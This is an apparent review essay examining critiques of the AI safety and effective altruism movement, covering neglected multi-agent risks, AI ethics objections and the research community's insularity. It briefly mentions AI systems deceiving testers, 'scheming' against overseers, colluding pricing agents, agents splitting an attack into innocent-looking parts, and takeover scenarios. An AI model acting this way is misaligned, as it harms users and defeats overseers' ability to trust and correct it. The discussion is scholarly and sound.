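| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep reacting to each other | Trading programs sell because others are selling |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others believe | Neither side will deliver first, so a good deal fails |
| Emergent agency | A group gains goals or abilities that no member has | Several harmless tools together can plan a break-in |
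| Multi-agent security | Groups create new openings for attackers | Many agents each carry out a small, innocent-looking part of an attack |

Critch and Krueger's argument is central to this work. Hammond and colleagues cite it for the point that agents can serve their own users faithfully and still come into conflict if the users' interests diverge. They also agree with Critch that people have "systematically underappreciated and understudied" such risks, but they explain the neglect differently. They say that groups of advanced agents were still rare in early 2025 and mostly worked in controlled settings such as automated warehouses, and that researchers had not yet learned how to make even one advanced AI safe.

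The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) organised *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* after early discussions with members of the British government's AI safety taskforce in 2023. Its 44 authors include Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), as well as researchers from Google DeepMind and many universities. CAIF funds cooperative AI research, so it has an interest in calling the subject neglected, but others saw the same gap. *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) notes that researchers had studied attacks on single agents extensively, and presents groups of agents as an essential next step.

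### How much of the research is about many systems?

The best available count suggests that work on safety among many agents is still rare at the main machine learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR from 2019 to 2026. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety and gave each one main topic. Safety among many agents was the main topic of only 45 papers (1.9%), compared with 657 for interpretability.

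Christiano's 2% was a share of all the papers at one conference, so this figure is not an update of it. The method may miss relevant work. A paper on how software agents learn to share a resource could count as general machine learning, and one in which an AI criticises another AI's answers could count as oversight. The count leaves out workshops, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. It also combines eight years, so it can't show whether the share has risen since Critch's post.

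It also doesn't show that the movement caused the neglect. Only about 600 of the safety papers had a confirmed link to one of the safety organisations or funders that the survey tracked. In 2026 the figure was 150 out of 954. The search will have missed some links, but most of the authors apparently didn't need these groups' approval or money, and the field still produced few papers on systems with many agents. The movement's ideas could have influenced them in other ways. A better test would use the survey's public data to compare the 600 papers with the rest. If the linked papers dealt with many agents even less often, Critch's charge would look stronger.

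Researchers who try to connect AI safety with AI ethics rarely discuss these problems either. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found 163 papers that engaged seriously with both fields or tried to combine their concerns. Only six discussed whether many AI systems can be unsafe together even if each is safe alone, making this the rarest of 15 themes.

Neglect is less evident in research on AI agents. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of ways to test such agents, classifies 47 of its 262 papers (18%) as mainly about systems with several agents. The share partly reflects the review's design, which made such systems one of its five headings, but it suggests that interest is growing along with the technology. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers agents that work across organisational boundaries. Google DeepMind and others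 also joined CAIF's 2026 funding call, so CAIF is no longer the subject's only funder.

LessWrong has changed as well. *Extreme power concentration*, a research map on the site, discusses how AI could let a few people rule without anyone else's cooperation. Rulers have always depended on soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could stall, and AI agents might do neither. This is close to the kind of thinking Critch said the community avoided, but one post isn't enough to tell whether the average reader has become more willing to do it.

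## Why do AI ethics researchers object to the movement's priorities?

Critch wanted people who fear an AI catastrophe to think harder about power. Many AI ethics researchers go further and doubt that preventing one should be the top priority. They object that effective altruists draw attention away from present harm, that the movement's ideas descend from eugenics, that a small group decides what counts as safety, and that the movement's calculations account poorly for rights and democracy. Critics often make these objections together, but each needs different evidence, so a good answer to one may not answer the others.

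### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

The best-known critic is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models and later founded the research institute DAIR. Less than three weeks after FTX failed, Gebru (2022) argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that the movement was driving the AI research agenda and creating "a race to proliferate harmful systems". This is a more serious charge than distraction, because she thinks the people who warn about AI also help to make it worse.

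Companies might welcome warnings about a runaway superintelligence because the danger costs them nothing in the near term, Müller and Spielkamp argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions. A company's profits are safe unless AI escapes control, in which case profits no longer matter. A rule against chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions, however, could reduce revenue this year. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that made a similar argument and called for serious talk about "actual risks" instead.

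"Attention" can mean public concern, lawmakers' time, research or money, and the evidence differs for each.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. Their three experiments in 2024 involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, about either existential threats, present harms such as bias, or AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI might do.

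Headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of its capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 points. Only in the second experiment was there any sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. People who had read them thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

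*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which goes too far. Reading five headlines is little exposure compared with years of news coverage. A participant can also rate both dangers at nine out of ten, but a ministry that can fund only one investigation has to choose between them.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the distraction argument into claims that talk of existential risk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, turns public debate towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for it. They found them largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. California's governor,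 Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

Swoboda and colleagues grant that some trade-offs exist. Removing biased text from training data, for example, might do little to stop a system from escaping human control. The team chose its own legislative examples, and one member, Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Newsom's bills show that lawmakers didn't ignore present harms, but they might have passed more such laws if nobody had mentioned extinction.

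Silva and Serena Oduro counted papers at ten AI conferences and found that ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, staying between 5% and 7% of all papers. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 over the same period, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers. The growth of safety research therefore didn't shrink ethics research, though it may have drawn away students and reviewers who would otherwise have helped ethics research grow faster.

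It is harder to show that AI safety has drawn money away from AI ethics. Müller and Spielkamp point to Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety, but Moskovitz and Tuna would probably not have spent that money on AI ethics otherwise, since their foundation's other interests included global health. It is more plausible that safety work takes money from ethics work inside a company or government department with a single budget for responsible AI.

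Experts also don't divide neatly into those who worry about future risks and those who worry about present ones. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three of 24 risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. No single risk dominated. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.

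The distraction objection is weakest when it calls the risks "speculative". Gebru's article appeared on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and improvements in AI since then have made it harder to dismiss dangerous systems as hypothetical, although they haven't made discrimination or surveillance any less harmful.

### Does it matter where the ideas came from?

In a longer argument published in 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, blamed seven ideologies for the desire to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. The ideologies' initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and create new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect superhuman machine intelligence fairly soon. In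 Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that Bostrom, for example, had ties to so many of these groups that listing them all each time became unmanageable.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) sets out Gebru and Torres's argument, which begins with Francis Galton and later eugenicists, who wanted to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children. From the 1990s, genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within one generation, and Gebru and Torres call the hope of doing so a second wave of eugenics. They trace the rest of the bundle to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists had also developed.

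Gebru and Torres argue that the connection is more than historical. The seven groups share many people and donors, and their members expect technology to bring either paradise or extinction. Gebru and Torres also find the eugenicists' preoccupation with IQ, and some of their prejudices, among these members. They conclude that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI, even though not everyone in the race believes in them. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises the result as systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their makers use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

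Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on their claims about eugenics. An engineer can test a program that reads X-rays because she knows what it is for. When a system is advertised for everything, nobody can list all its uses or design tests that cover them. Gebru and Torres want developers to build systems with a defined purpose instead.

The most common reply to the historical argument is that it amounts to guilt by association. *Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, objects that anyone can group a belief with bad ones and then condemn them all. A critic could discredit any atheist this way by listing the killings of godless regimes. The seven ideologies are not an arbitrary set, because many people do belong to several of these groups, but overlapping membership can't show that a belief is false or that it caused a particular decision.

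Brennan concedes more in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which makes the argument more persuasive. Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume human minds aren't unique and that AI will do much to determine the future, and that a label can help outsiders notice this. But Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Many effective altruists also worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

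Brennan also accuses Torres of relying on thought experiments. For instance, Yudkowsky argued that it would be better to torture one person than to let an unimaginably large number of people get dust specks in their eyes. Philosophers use such cases to test principles, and Brennan sees little evidence that anyone in the movement has acted on these. Brennan is responding mainly to Torres's own articles. The 2024 paper also draws on investigative reporting and histories of eugenics, so the charge of selective evidence is weaker against it.

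The claim of descent from eugenics fits some parts of the movement better than others. The earliest work on AI safety had close ties to transhumanism, but GiveWell and Giving What We Can grew out of Singer's essay on famine and an interest in comparing charities. A forum post, *Exploring the anti TESCREAL ideology*, applies the same method to the critics and traces their rhetoric to twentieth-century theological arguments about determinism and the millennium. If that history doesn't refute Gebru and Torres, a historical link to eugenics doesn't by itself refute a case for AI safety.

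An idea's ancestry matters more if its old assumptions still affect what people do. For example, developers who treat intelligence as a single scale, on which more is always better, may overlook people whom a system serves badly. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) distinguishes the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, and argues that the TESCREAL criticism applies to one conception, which gives AGI a special place in human history. Someone who rejects that conception can still work on AI safety, for example by trying to stop a medical chatbot from giving dangerous advice.

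### Whose harm counts as a safety problem?

In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published "AI safety on whose terms?" in *Science*. Silva and Oduro raise that question more pointedly, drawing on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the well-off white man, as if he were all of humanity. In their view, AI safety researchers do the same when they describe harms that would reach this man as catastrophes and harm to Black people as bias.

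The safety frameworks that AI companies publish offer some support for this objection. Most set thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model that could help someone make a chemical weapon would trigger extra safeguards, but under most frameworks a model that systematically disadvantaged Black applicants for housing would not. NVIDIA's framework is an exception because it refers cases of large-scale unlawful discrimination to an ethics committee.

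Silva and Oduro also used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers published between 2020 and 2025.

| | Safety papers (2,182) | Ethics papers (4,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Rely on automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Include studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | None | 1.8% |

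Only eight of the safety papers mentioned race. This is partly because Silva and Oduro told the model to class research on social bias as ethics unless it was mainly about the safety of advanced systems, so a paper on racial bias in a chatbot would usually count as ethics. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this problem and add a measure that avoids it. Of the 254 safety and ethics papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in the vocabulary of safety.

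Some individual papers support the ethics researchers' case better than the totals do. Several found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make a model behave well, harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Safety measures cause the harm in these cases, yet the researchers who study it present their work as ethics.

The data give less support to the idea that fear of catastrophe has taken over research. Only 28 safety papers (1.3%) covered dangerous capabilities, biological risks, deception by AI systems or ways to control them. Nearly three-quarters covered interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The survey of three conferences also found that most people who wrote safety papers have no confirmed link to effective altruist funders, so the movement isn't solely to blame for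 what the papers leave out.

Critics from poorer countries ask a similar question. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy parties in the global North rank extinction as the most important risk. It mentions Kenya, where misinformation was a serious problem before language models existed. It only partly sides with AI ethics, because it argues that a focus on immediate harms also fails to capture what AI may do to the global South.

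When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered roughly that extinction would kill everyone, including the people whom safety research overlooks. That is true, but it doesn't settle how much surveillance people should put up with in the meantime, or who should decide.

A better reply is that donors may choose their own causes, and nobody expects a malaria charity to put its choice to a public vote. This defence becomes weaker when donors' priorities reach public policy. Müller and Spielkamp mention an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed Max Katz with the American senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows access, but nobody has shown that it changed a decision. Still, people who have to live under a law have a claim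 to be heard about it that they don't have over a private gift.

### Can a calculation settle the question?

Müller and Spielkamp object most strongly to the way effective altruists compare problems. Nobody can measure the probability of human extinction through repeated trials, as they could with a coin toss, so the probabilities effective altruists use are personal judgements. Multiplying them by trillions of future lives makes them look more exact than they are.

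Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that the method favours dangers that are easy to model. Violations of human rights might weaken democracy, and weak democracies might then fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone. They think this route to collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI, though longtermists pay it much less attention. They admit that showing such a bias would take empirical research.

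Their deeper objection is that some wrongs shouldn't be weighed against benefits at all. Suppose an airport can install a face recognition system that saves 900,000 travellers ten minutes each. But its mistakes lead guards to detain 100 people for a day, most of them from one ethnic minority. The travellers save 9 million minutes and the detainees lose 144,000, so the system is worth installing if only total time counts.

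An analyst might answer that detention is much worse than queuing and count each minute of it 60 times. The harm rises to 8.64 million minutes, which is still less than the benefit. If each minute counts 70 times, the harm is 10.08 million minutes, more than the benefit, and the airport should not use the system. The calculation can't show which weight is right, so whoever picks the weight decides the policy. A member of the minority might reject the calculation altogether and say that no amount of time saved by other people justifies detaining someone whose face a machine misreads.

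Brennan describes effective altruists who stop following an argument once it demands something terrible, which they call "getting off the crazy train". This makes them less dangerous than their thought experiments suggest, but Brennan admits that they struggle to find a principled point at which to stop.

Brennan also argues that the dispute is really about facts. Someone who believes AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, this seems only partly right. Suppose only the eight billion people alive today count, and the risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all is 0.1%. Spending $1 billion to cut that risk by a hundredth would then save 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each, so malaria nets would be the better buy at $4,000. If the risk is 1%, the same proportional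 cut saves 800,000 lives at $1,250 each, and AI safety is the better buy even without counting future generations. The cost per life is equal at a risk of about 0.3%. So two people who put the risk at 0.1% could agree on every fact and still choose differently, because one counts future lives and the other doesn't.

Defenders also argue that large funders such as Open Philanthropy spread their money over several causes and don't let one enormous number override everything else. This is a good answer to Müller and Spielkamp's claim that longtermist calculations make genuine dialogue impossible. It will not satisfy a researcher who studies biased welfare software, because the money for helping people alive today goes largely to global health, and the money for AI is concentrated on the highest-stakes risks.

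Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose to end the contest by using "AI safety" only in its broad sense. The narrower usage separates problems that have the same cause. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and instructions for bombs because similar text was in its training data. The narrower usage also rewards presentation, because two teams can run much the same experiment and only the one that mentions future systems gets credit for safety work.

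Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that companies stop keeping separate ethics and safety teams, that both kinds of research appear in the same venues, and that funders consider projects that never mention catastrophe. They also recommend that governments that consult experts on AI safety hear from people who study social harms. They don't think these changes have to hurt work on catastrophes, since it will do well in an open comparison if it prevents the most harm. But they suspect that it won't do better than other work.

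This is a strong answer to the complaint about misplaced attention, and it would give more people a say in what counts as safety. But an effective altruist could adopt the definition and keep the same priorities, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to rank projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent, which is close to what the movement says it already does. Their proposal would remove an automatic preference for catastrophic risks, but it would not settle the argument over estimates of harm.

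Defining AI safety as harm reduction does least to answer the objection to calculation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that questions of power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, and they leave much of that work outside AI safety. For example, a city might use AI to allocate public housing without telling applicants how the system decides. The system might make fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced, and so reduce harm, but an applicant could still object that she has no way to challenge a decision about her own home.

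AlgorithmWatch's alternative still uses measurement, through assessments that systematically compare risks to fundamental rights, state the limits of the comparison and include a range of views. This approach seems better suited to a public authority than to a donor choosing between charities. Someone would still have to decide which right to protect first when the budget covers only one.

### Do the objections reach cooperative AI?

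Some of this criticism applies less to cooperative AI because the field deals with institutions and with people whose values differ. For example, CAIF funded Procaccia's project on AI that serves a group whose members disagree, a democratic question that simply adding up welfare would not address.

The complaint about attention still applies to CAIF's preference for very large benefits and much more advanced systems. It applies less to research on pricing programs that collude, since these cost shoppers money whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence. The field is also too small to displace much other work. Silva and Oduro found only 19 papers on multi-agent safety.

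Criticism of cooperative AI research for its roots in effective altruism applies more to the field's donors than to its methods. CLR and the Swiss nonprofit that endowed CAIF came out of effective altruism, but the research relies on game theory and DeepMind's work on social dilemmas, which originated elsewhere.

The field has a harder time avoiding the question of who decides. CAIF's first proposed trustees came from universities, technology companies and a donor, and none was there to represent consumers or workers. Those groups have a lot at stake if AI agents negotiate wages and prices, especially people who can't afford a capable agent.

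The objection to calculation is the most serious one for cooperative AI, because the field aims to improve joint welfare. Suppose two AI agents negotiate a monthly rent and always settle halfway between the least the landlord would accept and the most the tenant would pay. The landlord would accept as little as $1,000. A tenant with other options would pay up to $1,400, so the rent is $1,200 and the joint gain is $400. A tenant with nowhere else to go would pay up to $1,800, so the rent is $1,400 and the joint gain is $800. The second deal is twice as good by joint gain, although the more desperate tenant pays $200 more for the same flat.

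Both agents have cooperated, and both parties are better off than they would be without a deal. Someone who studies AI ethics would still ask why the second tenant had so little choice. A law that capped the rent at $1,200 would help her, and such laws fall within the field as Dafoe and colleagues described it. But the combined gain would still be $800, so a researcher who looked only at that figure would see no difference.

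## Is the research community too closed to correct itself?

Some social scientists and some safety researchers think that people who study catastrophic risk from AI hear too little from outsiders with different training. If they are right, a mistake could last for years, because most of the people who could notice it would share the assumptions behind it. For example, a researcher who looks only at the combined gain from a negotiation needs an outsider to point out what that figure leaves out.

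### Four places where beliefs form

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher then at Princeton, began the best-known outside study of this community in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried was giving away money from FTX, the exchange he founded. She had long noticed a close-knit group at AI events and expected his money to increase its influence. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors took FTX grants to free themselves from teaching, without asking what the donor wanted to promote.

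Ahmed wrote *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, according to CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. The paper appeared in 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. The five researchers call the people they study an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and ask which practices keep it going. They examine web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other.

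The research community could plausibly become closed to correction through its forums and career advice. People who find the arguments unconvincing are more likely to leave at each step from campus group to safety job, so those who remain agree more and more, even if nobody has changed anyone's mind.

Forecasts can look better supported than they are. If nine of ten forecasters took their date from the tenth, a reader has one reason to believe it, not the ten she would have if each had done separate research. Discussion between forecasters can also correct errors, but a prize may discourage it. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes, whose organisers had to require each participant to publish at least three comments. Suppose one of ten equally skilled forecasters learns that a chip factory will open late.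 If she tells the others, all ten forecasts improve and she can expect about $5,000, an equal share of the prizes. She can expect more if she keeps quiet, because only her own forecast improves. One leading forecaster admitted to commenting less for this reason.

A research paper's authors and reviewers may accept the same premises, so a reviewer may check an experiment on deceptive AI carefully without asking whether the danger it imitates is realistic. In a prize competition, the sponsor chooses the question and the judges, so entrants have a reason to write what those judges will find persuasive.

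### What agreement is worth

The community's beliefs could still be true. Climate scientists also train each other's students and review each other's papers, and they are right about the climate. But when a community is closed, its members' agreement loses its value as evidence.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is very dangerous. Suppose also that an open research community would conclude that AI is very dangerous 90% of the time if this is true and 10% of the time if it is false. If that community reaches this conclusion, she should raise her estimate to 50%. A closed community might reach the same conclusion 90% of the time if it is true and 80% of the time if it is false, in which case its conclusion should raise her estimate only to about 11%. The community's arguments might still be good, but she would have to examine them herself.

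Ahmed and her co-authors can't supply the percentages for such a calculation. They describe how beliefs spread in a single community and don't cover others, including AI ethics, so they can't show that this one is unusually closed. According to UC Santa Cruz (2025), Ahmed has since begun interviewing the community's members for another study, but interviews within one community would have the same limit.

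In the conference data that Roytburg and Miller collected, 73.5% of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher were with another safety researcher. The figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%, so on this measure the critics are nearly as insular as the safety researchers.

The special issue itself came out of a similar situation. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they gathered papers about power in AI that had struggled to find a publisher, and had the contributors review one another's work. Earlier reviewers had often objected that such papers were too negative about the AI community. Safety researchers similarly say they built their own forums because established scientists ignored them for years. In both cases, friendly reviewers let work appear that might otherwise have gone unpublished, but they were also less likely to challenge its premises.

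Ahmed's complaint about the lack of disclosure is stronger. She and her colleagues had seen forum users advise each other not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. A policymaker who hears the same warning from two groups, without knowing they are connected, will mistake it for two independent warnings.

### Criticism from inside

In *How effective altruists ignored risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer (2023) describes challenging the field from within. By 2021, Cremer, a student at Oxford, and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought that much of the methodology in existential risk research made no sense. Their paper, "Democratising Risk", argued that people elsewhere might not share Silicon Valley's idea of a good future. People also reasonably disagree about which risks are worth taking, so Cremer and Kemp wanted a fair procedure for deciding.

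Some effective altruists urged Cremer and Kemp not to publish their paper, because donors might abandon the institutes where they worked. Others objected to the word "elitist" or complained that the paper wasn't "loving enough". Cremer and Kemp spent months defending it. After it came out, readers left 253 comments, and about a dozen effective altruists wrote to Cremer privately to thank her or admit that they had been afraid to speak up.

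This is one author's account, and people who agreed with her had more reason to write to her, so the messages can't show how common the fear was. Even a few silent critics matter, though, because anyone who judges the community by its public forum will miss their objections.

Cremer also describes a draft scoring system leaked to her in 2019. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism were testing it as a way to rate conference attendees, and they planned to share the results with 80,000 Hours. The criteria included IQ and being "value-aligned". People who worked on global poverty or climate change got low scores, while those who worked on AI or for the movement's own organisations got the highest. The scheme's originator told her the centre had dropped it. If the centre had gone ahead, career help would have gone first to people who already agreed with its priorities.

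In early 2022 she proposed reforms to MacAskill, including rewards for whistleblowers and democratic control over some grants. He told her that the movement's leaders held a range of views, and she persuaded nobody to adopt the reforms. She thinks they would probably have reduced the movement's exposure to Bankman-Fried when FTX failed. Rewards for whistleblowers might plausibly have done this by bringing the warning signs to light. Democratic control over grants would have helped less if most voters also admired Bankman-Fried.

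Other insiders share some of her concerns. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the movement had made. Eight said it was too insular. Nine said it relied too much on abstract arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and four said that too many members deferred to a few leaders instead of thinking for themselves.

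The eight meant different things by "insular". Two said that safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics, and two wanted more contact with universities. Two thought that people trained in mathematics and computing undervalued other disciplines. One of these was Gillian Hadfield, the law professor who co-wrote the *Nature* commentary on cooperative AI. She said that safety researchers often treat "human values" as a fixed list that everyone shares, whereas social scientists see norms as the result of how people deal with one another. In a closed community, a researcher with the wrong picture of values could spend years teaching them to a machine.

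Eight of McLean's 17 interviewees (47%) described their field as insular, but that share can't be generalised to all safety researchers. He chose people partly for their range of opinion and partly because he could reach them. Nobody from MIRI took part, although several interviewees criticised it. He also didn't raise every topic with everyone, so the other nine may have agreed, disagreed or never considered the matter. All 17 took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and readers in *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture of AI*, a forum discussion of the interviews, argued about how independent the interviewees were of Open Philanthropy. Their views and possible ties make them a poor sample of expert opinion, but also make their criticism of the movement harder to dismiss as hostility.

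The interviewees also disagreed a good deal. Seven accepted some version of the misaligned AI takeover story, and two explicitly rejected it. Some thought the movement's public language too extreme, while David Krueger, Critch's co-author, thought it too timid. The community evidently tolerates some disagreement, although nobody in the sample doubted that the subject was important.

### Speed or scrutiny

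*The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that safety researchers escaped the slowness of universities by building their own institutions, but lost some useful checks in the process. Transformer, an AI news publication, published the article soon after Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

Even the fastest conferences take about three months to review a paper, which is a long time for somebody who expects superintelligence within a few years. Many researchers therefore post their results on LessWrong or as preprints. To join the more selective Alignment Forum, they must earn the trust of existing members, and doing alignment research for a living isn't enough. Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said that they were too busy, that they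 didn't know how to write such papers, and that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. The last answer is the most worrying because outsiders are the most likely to notice what the group has overlooked.

Transformer reports that specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods. It also reports that other researchers compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its overseers, with attempts to teach apes language about 50 years ago. Scientists who hoped the apes could talk tended to read too much into their signs, and a researcher who expects a model to scheme might similarly read a plan into an odd answer. The researchers who make this comparison take scheming seriously and want stricter experiments.

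Ordinary peer review would be only a partial remedy. Reviewers in computer science are unpaid and overworked, and some have ChatGPT write their reviews. Sending more papers to conferences might therefore help more by exposing the work to readers with different assumptions than by catching errors.

In July 2026, Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a code of conduct for safety research in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. Navaie's starting point is that an ordinary AI paper shows that a system can do something, while a safety paper often has to show that a system won't do something, which takes much more evidence. For example, if a model passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The rate could be higher still if the model behaves better during testing.

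The code has eight principles, which journals, funders and companies could use to score a paper. One principle calls for independent verification. The code also sets out four levels of disclosure, so that authors can protect trade secrets or dangerous details without withholding everything.

Navaie tried out some related measures on ten alignment papers. None cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attack on its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations substantively, which suggests the authors were candid about weaknesses even though nobody else had checked their work.

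The pilot covered only ten papers, and Navaie classified them alone. If a quarter of all alignment papers had independent checks, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. The measure may also be too strict, since a paper can't cite a replication published after it, and replications usually are. The pilot included no ordinary machine learning papers for comparison, and Navaie says independent verification is limited in that field too. The pilot is therefore better evidence that safety research lacks outside checks than that insularity is the cause.

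If only one company adopted the code, it would pay for audits while its rivals published freely, so Navaie treats adoption as a coordination problem. Even if everyone adopted it, the code would do little about shared assumptions unless some of the people checking papers came from outside the community.

### Does criticism change anything?

Defenders can point out that the community listens to its critics. In *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, a LessWrong discussion of McLean's findings, one safety researcher went through the complaints and agreed that the field needs more contact with universities, adding that what people do to get published often improves the science. But the researcher defended terms such as "x-risk" as useful, and said that years of neglect by the scientific establishment had had a lasting effect on the community.

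Effective altruists have also paid for criticism through an essay contest. Cremer wrote that they congratulated themselves on the contest but changed nothing that mattered. A contest gives critics a reason to write, but it may not make any decision easier to challenge if insiders choose the winners and nobody has to act on the winning essays.

Safety researchers now also publish much more at the main conferences, where outsiders can review their work. Roytburg and Miller found 510 papers on safety or ethics in 2020 and 1,871 in 2024, and Silva and Oduro found that the number of safety papers grew faster than the number of ethics papers. This growth is good for the field, but it doesn't show that the original community has opened up, because much of it may come from people who were never part of that community.

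The field's shift from theoretical to empirical research is better evidence that it can correct itself than a comment thread is. Four of McLean's interviewees criticised the field's highly theoretical research, but mostly as a fault of the past. Evan Hubinger, who defended MIRI's early theoretical work, said that researchers then had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, and that the best work now is all empirical. The correction perhaps came later than it could have. The LessWrong commenter noted that researchers could have studied how to trick Go-playing programs soon after a strong one became freely available in 2017, and could have tried interpretability on simpler models.

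The movement has also changed its mind about government. Three interviewees said that it had long underestimated public opinion and policy as ways to make AI safer, and many of its members now work on them. In both cases, outside events probably did more to persuade people than critics did. Better models made experiments easy, and ChatGPT's release got politicians' attention. No such event settles who should control grants or whose idea of a good future counts, and Cremer failed to bring about change on either question.

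### Right about AI, but right about harm?

Defenders also argue that the community has earned some trust by being right early. In 2015, members of the movement were already choosing careers on the assumption that AI would transform society, though researchers had not yet invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Until quite recently, most academics regarded the subject as "very fringe", Krueger told the publication Transformer. AI then improved faster than most computer scientists expected, so anyone who dismissed the warnings because few experts shared them made a mistake.

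But the community made several kinds of forecast, and they have fared differently.

| Forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|
| AI will improve quickly and matter a great deal | This was right, and most experts didn't expect it |
| Powerful AI will reason its way to general intelligence from first principles | This was largely wrong, since today's systems learn from huge amounts of human data |
| AI systems may deceive the people who test them | Experiments have produced examples, but researchers dispute what some of them mean |
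| Misaligned AI will take over or wipe out humanity | This hasn't happened, and nobody can test it safely |

The second forecast matters because some of the theories of harm relied on it. Jamie Bernardi, one of McLean's interviewees, said the field had imagined an agent that would seek power as a logical step towards almost any goal. He suggested that if a language model seeks power, it may have learned to do so from people. The danger could be just as great, but the remedy might be different. Another interviewee, Alex Turner, said Bostrom was wrong to think that training an AI with rewards inherently makes it seek the reward itself.

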